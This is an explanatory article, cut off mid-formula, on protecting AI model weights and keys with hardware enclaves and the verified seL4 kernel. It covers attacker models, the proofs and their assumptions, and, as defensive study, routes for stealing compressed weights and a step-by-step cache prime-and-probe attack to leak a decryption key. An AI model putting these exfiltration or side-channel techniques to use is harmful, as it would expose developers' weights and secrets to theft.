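# Hardware Enclaves and Formally Verified Kernels for Protecting AI Model Weights and Signing Keys

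## What has to be protected, and from whom

A hardware enclave is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who run it. A formally verified kernel is the core of an operating system whose code has a computer-checked mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Both techniques are older than large language models, and AI developers now look to them to protect model weights and signing keys.

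Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, adapt it or sell access to it without paying for the training. A signing key is a secret number that a system uses to sign software, login tokens or statements so that other machines accept them as genuine. An attacker who copies the key can produce signatures that nobody can tell from the real ones.

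### Secrets in use

Disk encryption protects a secret in storage, and protocols such as Transport Layer Security (TLS) protect it as it crosses a network, but neither protects it while a machine is computing with it. To produce a single word, a language model multiplies its input by successive layers of weights, which normally have to be decrypted and held where the arithmetic units can reach them. Signing likewise requires arithmetic on the key.

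*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from the point that inference (running a trained model) requires full access to the weights, inputs and outputs. On an unprotected server, all of these are plaintext in memory and on the connections between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Anyone with enough privilege on the machine can read them there, and so can someone with physical access and the right equipment. The industry calls preventing this with hardware confidential computing.

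Homomorphic encryption would in principle close this gap without special hardware. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers so that the result, once decrypted, matches what the same arithmetic would have given on the plain ones. But it is poorly suited to language models. CKKS, the scheme that recent systems use, handles addition and multiplication, so engineers have to approximate every other function with polynomials. It also allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it needs a slow refresh step.

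Speeds have still improved a good deal. The usual test is processing a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) with Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times don't include writing the answer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports a little under 100 seconds for each token written, so a reply of 200 tokens would take about five and a half hours. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which makes them up to several hundred times bigger than Llama-3-8B.

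These systems are slow, but arguably the bigger problem is that they encrypt the user's prompt and not the model weights. Fan and colleagues keep the weights in plaintext on the server and list them among the things they do not protect. Yu and colleagues also leave the model in plaintext on the server. A thief who broke into either server would still find the weights.

Encrypting the weights as well would require multiplying encrypted values together throughout the computation, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies as particularly compute-intensive. In the simplest arrangement, the answer would also be encrypted under the same key as the weights, so someone would have to hold a key that decrypts both.

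Enclaves have far less overhead. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing vendor, measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference on Nvidia's B200 processors and 30 to 40 percent with stock software. They did not test whether the protection holds.

### The layers of a server

Applications, such as the program that serves the model, a web server or a logging tool, sit at the top of a server's software. The kernel beneath them allocates memory and processor time. A rented machine usually also has a hypervisor below the kernel. The hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own kernel, and can normally read the contents of all of them. Firmware, the software that comes with the circuit board and chips, starts before any other software, and parts of it keep running afterwards. The hardware is the lowest layer and includes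 the processor, memory chips and accelerators. The accelerators are mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a model's arithmetic and have their own memory.

The processor uses privilege levels to enforce the ranking among the software layers. A program in user mode can compute on its own data, but any instruction that would reconfigure the machine causes a fault that returns control to the kernel. The kernel runs in a privileged mode without that restriction, and the hypervisor runs in an even more privileged mode.

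Most of the separation between programs comes from page tables. A program uses only virtual memory addresses, and the processor translates each one to a physical address using a table that the kernel has filled in. If a program's table has no entry for some piece of physical memory, the program cannot access it. The kernel can therefore stop two programs from reading each other's secrets by leaving each program's private memory out of the other's table. The kernel itself can read both programs' memory because it writes the tables. A hypervisor keeps a second set of tables underneath, which gives it the same power over each kernel that the kernel has over its programs.

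Network cards, disks and GPUs read and write memory by direct memory access (DMA) while the processor does other work. The processor's page tables do not apply to this traffic, so a faulty or hijacked device could read any program's memory. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) restricts devices' access with page tables for devices, which the kernel or hypervisor fills in.

Model weights normally reach the GPU by direct memory access (DMA). *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that serving software copies the weights from the host's memory to the GPU's memory at start-up and leaves them there for as long as the service runs. The GPU reads them on every forward pass, which is one run of an input through the model. *CloakLM* also explains that, in a rented data centre, the model's developer controls the virtual machine and the software in it, while the cloud company owns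 the servers and the wiring between the chips. Other customers may share parts of that hardware.

The trusted computing base of a secret is everything that must work correctly for the secret to stay secret. On an ordinary server, it includes the kernel, hypervisor, firmware and hardware. Heiser (2026), who helped design the seL4 kernel, writes in his overview *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Using the usual rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, he infers that each has thousands of faults. A microkernel keeps only the few functions that need full privilege and moves the rest, including device drivers, into user mode. seL4, the first kernel with a proof of correctness for its code, has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

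### Four attackers

Attackers differ mainly in which layer they have got hold of, and four cases are worth keeping apart.

A **compromised application** lets the attacker run code in user mode. It may be a web server with a bug, a poisoned software library, or a program that another customer is allowed to run. To reach another program's secrets, the attacker needs a flaw in the kernel or a side channel, such as timing, that leaks information past the kernel. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao write that Linux developers historically planned for this attacker, plus a limited set of outsiders who come in through the network or a hardware port.

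A **compromised or dishonest host operator** controls the hypervisor, the host's kernel and often the firmware. From inside the victim's virtual machine, a rogue employee of the cloud company looks the same as a foreign agency that has broken into the company's management systems. Either can read the virtual machine's memory without exploiting a bug, because operators normally have that power. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who completely controls every machine and network outside the enclave, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. State-backed groups are a serious possibility. RAND, a research institute, has proposed five security levels for weights, and the top two are meant to withstand such groups.

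**Someone with physical access** might be a data-centre technician or a person who handled the server before it was delivered. This attacker can attach instruments to the wires between chips to read or alter the signals, which page tables do not protect. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed an entire neural network from the traffic between host and GPU.

An **insider who can change the approved code or policy** may never touch the server. Suppose a key management service (KMS), which holds encryption keys and releases them under a policy, gives the key for the weights only to an approved enclave program. Someone who can edit that policy can approve a different program, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that anyone with this permission can technically decrypt the model. Someone who can add code to the approved program before it is built can make it leak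 the weights even though every security mechanism works as designed. An outsider can also steal these permissions by taking over an administrator's account.

### A terabyte and thirty-two bytes

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. A thief who keeps to 1 megabit per second to avoid being noticed needs about 93 days. A 256-bit key, by contrast, is only 32 bytes.

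| Rate of the leak | 1 TB of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.26 microseconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 1 bit per second | about 250,000 years | 4 minutes 16 seconds |

Their size gives weights some protection. A thief can't take more data over a data centre's network than the network sends out, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes tight limits on outgoing traffic. This protection is weaker than the table suggests, because weights can be compressed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a small model to about 1.15 bits per weight with little loss, and estimates that such methods could cut the time for a theft from months to days. Traffic limits can't protect a 32-byte key, because any server that answers requests sends out more data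 than that.

Once the owner has encrypted the weights, the secrecy of the whole terabyte depends on a 32-byte key. (This key decrypts data and does not sign anything, but it is as small as a signing key and leaks as fast.) A thief can copy the encrypted file first, perhaps from a storage service that is less well protected than the inference server, and obtain the key later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this risk under its usual name, "harvest now, decrypt later". A side channel that leaks one bit per second, a negligible rate next to a terabyte, would reveal the whole key in under five minutes, and the thief could then decrypt the weights. Changing the key afterwards does not protect the copy already taken.

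Weights and keys also differ in how a machine uses them. The GPU reads weights in bulk on every forward pass, so they have to be in plaintext close to very fast hardware, along with the drivers and numerical libraries it needs. To use a signing key, a program sends a short digest of the data to be signed and gets back a signature, typically a few dozen to a few hundred bytes long. The key never has to leave the component that does the signing, which can be a very small program or a dedicated device.

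Even with the narrow interface, an attacker who cannot copy the key can still collect valid signatures by sending requests for as long as the access lasts. The equivalent for weights would be sending prompts to the model, as customers normally do.

### What a kernel guards, and what an enclave guards

A kernel isolates programs from one another and is the main barrier against a compromised application. A formal proof can show that this isolation is correct. But a kernel, even a verified one, offers little protection against the host operator, who can load a different kernel or read memory from the layer below. The proof also does not cover the hardware. In Heiser's words, any operating system, verified or not, is "at the mercy of the underlying hardware".

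An enclave protects a program from the kernel it runs on and from the machine's operator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines the technique by its ability to protect data even when an attacker has compromised the operating system. The operator can still start the program, deny it processor time or switch it off, but cannot read it. The hardware also signs a statement of what code the enclave contains, a step called attestation, so that the owner of a secret can check the code before sending the secret in. Enclaves that encrypt their memory also offer some defence against physical access, which a kernel cannot provide, though how much varies between products.

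Neither technique stops the insider, because both enforce whatever code and policy somebody has approved. The remedies that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for altered code are mostly procedural, such as letting all parties audit the enclave's source code and independently rebuild the program to confirm that it matches.

An enclave also doesn't make the program inside it secure. A bug in the code that parses incoming data can still leak the secret. This matters most for confidential virtual machines, a kind of enclave that holds a whole virtual machine with its own kernel and often many programs. A compromised application may then be inside the enclave, where only that kernel separates it from the weights.

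## What the seL4 proofs establish

A kernel can fail to isolate programs because its rules are wrong or because its code does not follow them. Researchers have proved that seL4's code follows its rules and, on some processors, that those rules isolate programs from one another. The proofs rest on assumptions about the hardware and small parts of the kernel's own code.

The researchers wrote the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Every step has to pass through a small core, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle should not make a false theorem look proved. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) calls errors in the proof itself "a non-issue in practice". Researchers can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Isabelle then treats the unproved step as an assumption. The team removed the last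 "sorry" from the main proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

### From specification to machine code

The proofs connect four descriptions of the kernel, which Proofcraft's *sel4 verification* shows as a stack. (Proofcraft is a company that the leaders of the proof work founded.) From the top down, they are:

- The **abstract specification** describes what each system call does, a system call being a request from a program to the kernel. It leaves out most of how the kernel does it. In 2013 it was 4,970 lines long.
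- The **design specification**, also called the executable specification, adds data structures and algorithms in enough detail that a computer can run it.
- The **C code** is what the programmers maintain. A tool translates it into Isabelle, so the proof applies to the code itself and nobody has to write a separate model of it by hand.
- The **binary** is the machine code that the compiler produces and the processor runs.

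The link between one description and the next is called refinement. Murray and colleagues define it for state machines whose transitions include system calls, interrupts and the ordinary steps of user programs. Write execution(M, s, e) for the set of observable states that machine M can reach from state s by the sequence of transitions e. A concrete machine C refines an abstract machine A if, for every s and e,

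execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e)

The proof shows that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow. This rules out a buffer overflow that overwrites another program's data, because the specification allows no such behaviour.

There are infinitely many sequences e, so nobody can check them one by one. The usual method is to first define when a concrete state matches an abstract one. For example, a linked list in memory might match a set of threads (running strands of a program). The proof then shows that, when two states match, every transition from the concrete state has a corresponding transition from the abstract state, and the resulting states also match. Induction extends this result to sequences of any length. Most of these steps work only if the kernel's data already satisfy certain conditions, called invariants, such as that no two kernel objects overlap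 in memory. Murray and colleagues report that much of the effort went into proving these invariants.

Refinement is useful because it carries properties from the abstract specification down to the C code. The code's executions are a subset of the specification's, so if no execution of the specification changes memory without authority, no execution of the code does either. The team could therefore prove security for the short specification and get the result for the code. Murray and colleagues estimate that this saved about an order of magnitude of effort.

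Whether a system keeps a secret depends on how its executions with different secrets compare, and refinement does not automatically preserve such comparisons. For example, if a specification leaves open whether a call returns 0 or 1, an implementation that always returns the next bit of a key refines the specification but leaks the key. Murray and colleagues therefore chose a definition of confidentiality that permits no open choices whose outcome a program can see. They then spent about 23 person-months removing such choices from the specification.

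The step from C to binary raises a different problem because the compiler can introduce errors. The seL4 developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. C is also ambiguous enough that GCC could give a line a different meaning from the one assumed in the proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) mentions that GCC 14.2 miscompiled seL4_Yield on RISC-V chips. This is the call a program uses to give up its turn on the processor.

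Proving GCC correct would be a huge job, and translation validation avoids it. As Heiser explains, a separate set of tools takes the binary that GCC produced and proves that it has the same meaning as the C code has in the Isabelle proof. If GCC had changed the meaning, there would be no such proof to find. The compiler then no longer belongs to the trusted computing base. But the tools have to support each processor's instruction set, and so far the result exists only for ARMv7, a 32-bit Arm architecture, and 64-bit RISC-V, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. (Trustworthy Systems is the group that created seL4, now at UNSW Sydney.)

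### Capabilities

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, with a set of rights to that object, such as read or write. The kernel stores all capabilities in its own memory. A program refers to one by its address in a table, and can make up an address but not a capability, since the kernel rejects addresses that lead nowhere. The holder of a capability can derive a weaker version from it, for example one that only allows reading, and can later revoke whatever it has derived.

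Mainstream systems usually attach a list of permitted users to each object instead. Heiser points out that this exposes them to "confused deputy" attacks, in which an attacker tricks a privileged program into misusing its rights. With capabilities, a program has to name the specific right it is using for each request.

Here is a small system that will serve as an example for the theorems. It has three domains, which are groups of programs that the designer wants to keep apart:

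- The **network driver** receives a model's weights in encrypted form. It has capabilities for the network card's registers and a read-write capability for an input buffer.
- The **key holder** has the decryption key in a private page. It has a read-only capability for the input buffer and a read-write capability for an output buffer, where it puts the decrypted weights.
- The **model loader** has a read-only capability for the output buffer, plus its own private memory, and prepares the weights for use.

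Data can move from the driver to the key holder and from the key holder to the loader, but not back. The key holder therefore can't even acknowledge a block it receives from the driver, so the designer has to fix the pace in advance, for example at one block per turn.

### Integrity and availability

Stating the theorems requires an access control policy, which is a graph with a node for each domain and arrows marked with the authority one domain has over another, such as Read, Write or Receive. A policy covers a system state if it includes all the authority that the capabilities in that state confer.

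Murray and colleagues describe an earlier proof by Sewell and others (2011) that established two results about such policies. Authority confinement means that if a well-formed policy covers a state s, it also covers every state s′ that the system can reach from s in one step. Integrity means that every difference between s and s′ is a change the policy allows the running domain to make. A policy that covers the first state therefore covers all later ones, and the limit on changes holds for as long as the system runs.

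In the example, an attacker who has taken over the network driver can run any instructions and make any system calls in it. The attacker can fill the input buffer with garbage but cannot change the key, the key holder's code or the decrypted weights. No sequence of system calls can give the driver a capability that would allow those changes. The key holder still has to check what it reads, because the theorem does not prevent a program from acting on bad input.

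The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines availability to mean that no application can interfere with another's access to resources. Most kernels keep a shared pool of memory for their own records, which a hostile program can try to exhaust. seL4 protects access to memory by having no such pool. A program that wants a new thread must give the kernel some of its own free memory for the thread's records. A hijacked driver that created thousands of threads would therefore use up its own memory, not the key holder's. The domain scheduler can protect processor time similarly by giving each domain a fixed slice in a fixed order.

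### Confidentiality

The access control policy also determines where information may flow. The notation a ⇝ b means that information may flow from domain a to domain b. In the example, network driver ⇝ key holder and key holder ⇝ model loader. The driver may influence the loader through the key holder, but not directly. Such a policy is called intransitive. It is the natural choice when one trusted program has to check or transform everything that passes.

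Noninterference is the property that what one component does makes no difference to what another can observe, except through permitted channels. Murray and colleagues proved a version for intransitive policies that they call nonleakage. For all reachable states s and t, every domain p and every number of steps n:

if s ∼₀ t, and s ∼ᵢ t for every domain i in sources(n, s, p), then s′ ∼ₚ t′

The symbols have the following meanings:

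- s and t are two states of the whole machine, which may differ in some secret.
- s′ is any state that the system can reach from s in n steps, and t′ is any state that it can reach from t in n steps.
- s ∼ₚ t means that s and t look alike to p. Everything that p can read is identical in both states, and so is everything that the kernel would reveal to p through a system call.
- The subscript 0 stands for the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which domain runs. So s ∼₀ t means that the same domain is running in both states, with the same time left.
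- sources(n, s, p) is the set of domains that may influence p during the next n steps. For n = 0 it contains only p. For n + 1 steps, it contains every domain that belongs to the set for the remaining n steps whatever the next state turns out to be. It also contains the domain now running if, in every possible next state, that domain may send to a member of the remaining set.

If p is the network driver, sources(n, s, p) contains only the driver for every n, because no arrow in the policy leads to the driver. Two reachable states that differ only in the key and the decrypted weights match in everything visible to the driver and the scheduler. By the theorem, they still match in everything visible to the driver after any number of steps. An attacker in control of the driver would therefore find the same values in memory and get the same responses from the kernel whichever key the key holder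 had.

What can reach the model loader depends on which components run. If only the driver runs, it is not among the loader's sources, so nothing it does can reach the loader. If the key holder runs afterwards, both are among the loader's sources, because the driver may send to the key holder and the key holder may send to the loader. The designer intended this, but it also means the key holder can pass the loader anything it has, including the key. The loader can't read the key directly because it has no capability for the page that holds it. The key therefore stays private only if the key holder's program never copies it into the output buffer.

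The proof reduces the formula to a condition on single steps, which depends on whether the running domain is allowed to send to p. If it is not, the integrity theorem already shows that the step leaves p's view unchanged, so two states that looked alike to p before the step still look alike afterwards. If it is, the team had to show that p's new view depends only on p, the scheduler and the running domain, and this took most of the work. For example, when a program sends a notification to another domain, the kernel has to look at the receiving end to deliver it. The team went through every state the receiving end could be in and showed that the sender observes the same thing each time.

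Nonleakage allows any domain to observe the schedule, the passage of global time and the number of turns other domains have had. The formula also does not cover how long an individual operation takes, so it gives no protection against leaks through timing.

### When the wrong grant voids the guarantee

If the designer gives the key holder write access to the input buffer, perhaps so that it can mark blocks as finished, the policy then includes key holder ⇝ network driver. The theorem is still true, but it no longer protects the key from the driver, because the key holder is now one of the driver's sources. A bug could make the key holder write the key into the buffer, and the kernel would still meet its specification.

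Some real systems need such a grant. A model that serves customers has to send its answers out, so the loader, or whatever program runs the model, needs a channel to the driver. Information may then flow from the key holder to the loader and on to the network. The theorem still guarantees that nothing gets from the key holder to the driver except through the loader. This is useful because it shows the designer which program to examine, but the theorem doesn't distinguish an answer from a piece of the weights.

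Other mistakes make the theorems inapplicable. seL4 has synchronous channels, on which the sender waits until a receiver is ready. A capability for such a channel may include a right called Grant, which lets the sender transfer capabilities. If two domains share a channel with that right, their authority can grow beyond what the policy allows, so neither the integrity theorem nor the confidentiality theorem applies. Even without Grant, a synchronous channel carries information in both directions.

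Work on the proof also exposed leaks that surprised people who knew the kernel well. seL4 destroys an object when a program deletes the last capability for it, so the effect of a deletion depends on whether another domain still holds one. To fix this, the team required a spare copy of every capability that crosses between domains, kept where no program can delete it. Interrupts, the signals devices send to request service from the processor, also leaked information between domains, so the 2013 theorem requires all of them except the timer's to be off. The driver in the example would have to check its network card repeatedly for new data, and do so without DMA, which the proof assumes is disabled.

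A designer can also make a mistake in assigning programs to the kernel's scheduler domains. The seL4 Foundation states that confidentiality holds between these domains, not between arbitrary threads. Within a domain, threads run according to priority, so a low-priority thread can notice when a high-priority one has work to do. If the driver and the key holder shared a domain, with exactly the capabilities listed above, the driver still could not write to the key holder's memory, but the confidentiality theorem would not cover what the driver could find out.

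When seL4 boots, it gives the first user program complete authority over the machine. That program creates the domains, distributes the capabilities and then destroys itself. The security theorems apply to the resulting state, so a mistake in the setup makes their premises false.

The designer uses a language called capDL (capability distribution language) to describe which program should hold which capabilities, and an initialiser sets up the system from that description at boot. For configurations with verified initialisation, the team has proved that the resulting system conforms to the description. Someone still has to judge whether the description is a good one, because the initialiser would also have given the key holder read-write access to the input buffer if the designer had specified it.

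### The cost of the proofs and the record since 2009

Heiser puts the original proof of functional correctness at 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable frameworks. The proof has 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 for each line of code. Murray and colleagues give around 25 person-years for the same proof, and the frameworks may explain much of the difference. The security proofs took less work because they could build on this one. Integrity took about 10 person-months, and confidentiality took 51 person-months over a 21-month period.

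The proofs now run to well over a million lines, and someone has to repair them when the kernel changes. Heiser argues the cost is no higher than for conventionally engineered high-assurance software, which lacks such guarantees. He also says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a specification ten times as large would need about a hundred times the work, which is the main reason nobody has verified a kernel like Linux this way.

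Language models might reduce this cost. Isabelle checks a proof the same way whether a person or a program wrote it, so a model's mistakes would waste time but would not get a false theorem accepted. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes AI agents that write models, code and formal contracts for components that run on seL4, and then help test and verify them. This is a different and probably easier task than extending the kernel's proofs.

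The seL4 Foundation claims that, in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code or, since the integrity proof, an integrity defect. This is the project's own account, but a study of C compilers that the Foundation cites provides independent evidence that such proofs work in practice. Researchers spent about six processor-years looking for wrong output from CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. They found none in the version then under development, but they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested.

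The record of no defects applies only to code that the proofs cover. The Foundation says it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. Version 16.0.0, from July 2026, fixed a critical flaw that let a program with certain capabilities crash the whole system, even in some verified configurations. The flaw was in cache maintenance, which the proofs assume to be correct. Version 17.0.0 followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. These flaws are consistent with the claim that verified code has no defects, but they show that a verified configuration can still have them.

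### Which processors have which proofs

Each proof applies to one configuration of the kernel, meaning a processor architecture and a set of enabled features. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the properties proved for each configuration, but two of the proofs it lists as in progress are now complete. Proofcraft completed the integrity and confidentiality proofs for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, in 2026. It also proved functional correctness on 64-bit RISC-V for the mixed-criticality (MCS) version of seL4, which can limit how much processor time each task uses.

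| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code | Verified initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMv7 (32-bit), Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARMv7, i.MX8MM board | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| ARMv7 with hypervisor mode | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| AArch64 with hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
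| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Trustworthy Systems | Not listed |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, MCS | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| ARMv7 and AArch64, MCS | In progress | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| x86-64 | Yes, except the fast path | No | No | No | Not listed |

The fast path is separate, optimised code for the most frequent system calls. Only the Sabre Lite configuration has every proof in the table, and it runs on a small 32-bit development board. All the verified configurations use a single processor core, whereas server chips have dozens.

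Most servers use x86-64 processors from Intel or AMD, for which much less has been proved. The team has proved that the C code matches the specification, but not that the specification enforces integrity or confidentiality, and users have to trust the compiler. If someone built the three-domain example on an x86-64 server, none of the guarantees about the key would be fully proved, though they may well hold because the rules are much the same as on Arm.

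The x86-64 proof also excludes hypervisor mode, which seL4 needs to run virtual machines on such a server. Version 16.0.0 fixed a critical flaw in one such unverified configuration that let a malicious virtual machine, together with the program managing it, run arbitrary code inside the kernel.

seL4 can also be the kernel inside a confidential virtual machine. Alexander Weidinger of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, describes work on this for AMD's SEV-SNP in the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts. Since SEV-SNP runs on x86-64, a system of this kind could currently rely on the proof of functional correctness at most.

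## What the kernel proofs leave out

The seL4 proofs depend on unproved assumptions, which the project lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. The list is short enough for people to review each item by hand, which they could not do for every possible fault in an unverified kernel. But in July 2026, two of the assumptions turned out to be false in configurations that count as verified. The project also states that another assumption, the absence of unmodelled side channels, is false on real processors.

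### The assumptions one at a time

The proofs assume that the kernel's assembly code is correct. The Arm version has about 340 lines of it, and other architectures have a similar amount. This code mostly handles entering and leaving the kernel and accessing the hardware directly. When the processor switches between programs, the kernel has to save one program's registers and load the other's. If it missed a register, the network driver in the earlier example could read whatever the key holder had last put there.

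The proofs also leave out about 1,200 lines of boot code. They assume the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent state, and show that every later step preserves its invariants. If the boot code produced a state in which two kernel objects overlapped, the invariants would be false from the start and the proofs would not apply. Verified initialisation doesn't help, because it covers the user program that hands out capabilities after the kernel has booted. The team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification.

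A third omission is cache and address-translation management. The processor keeps recent page-table translations in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB) so that it doesn't have to read the tables for every access. If the kernel moved a page from the driver to the key holder but the old translation stayed in the TLB, the driver could still read the page, although the tables no longer allowed it. The proofs assume that the kernel clears such entries correctly and that these operations never affect the kernel's own behaviour.

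The kernel also uses virtual addresses for its own memory, which makes one part of the proof weaker than the rest. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the team justified this by proving a set of conditions. Isabelle checked the proof of each condition but can't check that the set is complete, so the team could have missed one.

The kernel proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes. Heiser gives the example of Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some memory cells so intensively that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A flipped bit in a page table could give the driver access to the key's page even if the kernel's code is correct. Other processor flaws have broken enclaves as well as kernels.

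Devices that use DMA are a bigger practical problem. The proofs assume that only the processor reads and writes memory, but whoever controls a network card's driver could make the card overwrite the kernel or send out the memory page that holds the key. The IOMMU can limit this, and Heiser describes using it this way in LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. But according to seL4's list, the proofs still hold only if somebody verifies the driver.

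Verifying drivers may be feasible for simple devices. Heiser reports that a LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver, and that automated tools look capable of verifying components of this size. GPU drivers are much larger, so an inference server built on seL4 would probably have to run an unverified driver and rely on the IOMMU.

The proofs also apply only to a single processor core, a limit that Heiser gives but the published list omits. On one core, the kernel finishes one system call before it starts the next. With two cores, one could revoke a capability while the other was using it, and the proofs don't cover this case. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) used a multicore version with a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at a time, but nobody has verified that version. Heiser said in March 2026 that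 the team was verifying a multikernel, in which each core has a separate kernel that shares no data with the others. Each of these kernels would run much as a single-core kernel does, which should make the existing proofs easier to reuse.

The remaining assumption is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption, which is false according to seL4's list. The proof covers storage channels in the kernel, where one program leaves something in memory or a register that another can read, but it does not cover timing channels.

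### The flaws fixed in July 2026

Version 16.0.0 fixed three security flaws, and two of them were in code that the proofs assume to be correct.

The cache-maintenance flaw let a program crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm processors without hypervisor mode. On these processors, a program can ask the kernel to clean the cache for a page of memory. The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, so a request with an out-of-date capability could cause a fault inside the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's release notes, all previous versions had this flaw. The affected configurations included the one with the most complete set of proofs.

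Heiser's claim a few months earlier that verification rules out kernel crashes holds only if cache maintenance cannot disturb the kernel, and in this case it did. An attacker could have caused a denial of service but would not have obtained any secrets. The program also needed capabilities that Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for building seL4 systems, do not give to their components.

The register flaw affected Arm processors in hypervisor mode. When it switched between threads, the kernel mishandled PAR_EL1, a register that a guest operating system reads to get the result of an address translation. With the right timing, one guest could overwrite the value before another had read it. The Foundation rates the flaw as medium severity, with a limited loss of integrity, and says it does not affect ordinary programs.

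In a verified configuration, one guest could change a value that belonged to another, which narrows the Foundation's claim about integrity defects. Neither flaw contradicts a theorem, because the project had listed the correctness of both kinds of code as an assumption. A user who had read the list would have known where such flaws could occur, but not that they existed.

The most serious of the three was the virtual-machine escape on x86-64. It affected versions 13 to 15, but only in configurations with hypervisor support, which have no proof. A proof would not necessarily have caught it. The release notes also list a correction to the register declarations of the same function, which suggests that the function contains assembly code. If so, a proof might have assumed that the faulty part was correct.

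Three flaws are also too few for a comparison between verified and unverified configurations. The Foundation provides more direct evidence that proofs find bugs. It says that work on proofs for the mixed-criticality version uncovered several of the issues fixed in this release.

Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes another gap, between the kernel and the programs that run on it. A proof that the key holder's program never copies the key into its output buffer would need precise facts about each system call, such as what is true after the program receives a message and what the kernel has left unchanged. The reference manual describes these effects in English, but nobody had proved that they hold in the abstract specification. Calls that wait for another program are the hardest, because any number of unrelated kernel operations can happen before they return. Sison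 reports that the proofs for some first cases are almost complete.

### How a cache leaks a key

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. It stores them in lines, which are 64 bytes long on x86 processors. Part of a line's address determines which set of the cache it can go into, and each set has room for only a few lines. A program can check whether its data are still in the cache by timing a read.

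Attackers can exploit this with a technique called prime-and-probe. In the running example, an attacker has taken over the network driver, which shares a core with the key holder:

1. The driver reads a buffer of its own that is as large as the cache, so that every line holds the driver's data.
2. The kernel switches to the key holder, which looks up a value in a table at a position that depends on part of the key. The processor loads that line and removes one of the driver's lines from the same set.
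3. The kernel switches back, and the driver reads its buffer again while timing each read. Most reads are fast, but one is slow because the line is no longer in the cache.
4. The slow read shows which set the key holder used. This reveals roughly where in the table it looked, and therefore something about the key.

The driver has read only its own memory, and the kernel has followed its specification. The confidentiality theorem is still true, because it compares the values the driver can read, not how long the reads take.

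Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack of this kind on GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. The old version they tested decrypted messages using a secret number. It did a squaring for every bit of that number and an extra multiplication only if the bit was 1, so the gap before the next squaring was longer after a 1. A spy program on a different core monitored the part of the shared cache that held the squaring code, and the gap lengths revealed the key.

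GnuPG leaked by accident, so this is a side channel. In a covert channel, the sender leaks on purpose, for example because someone has hidden malicious code in a program that handles secrets. Covert channels are usually faster, so researchers use them to measure the worst case. They also matter for programs without malicious code, because in the Spectre attacks the attacker makes the processor briefly run fragments of a program speculatively, and these fragments act as the sender.

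### Time protection

Ge and colleagues proposed that a kernel should prevent such leaks for all programs, just as it protects memory. Their design, called time protection, has three main parts, which they built into an experimental version of seL4.

**Partition the shared caches.** In a large cache, the part of an address that selects the set overlaps with the page number. A given page of physical memory can therefore occupy only one region of the cache, which is called its colour. For a cache of size S, with w lines in each set and pages of size P, the number of colours is

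S / (w × P)

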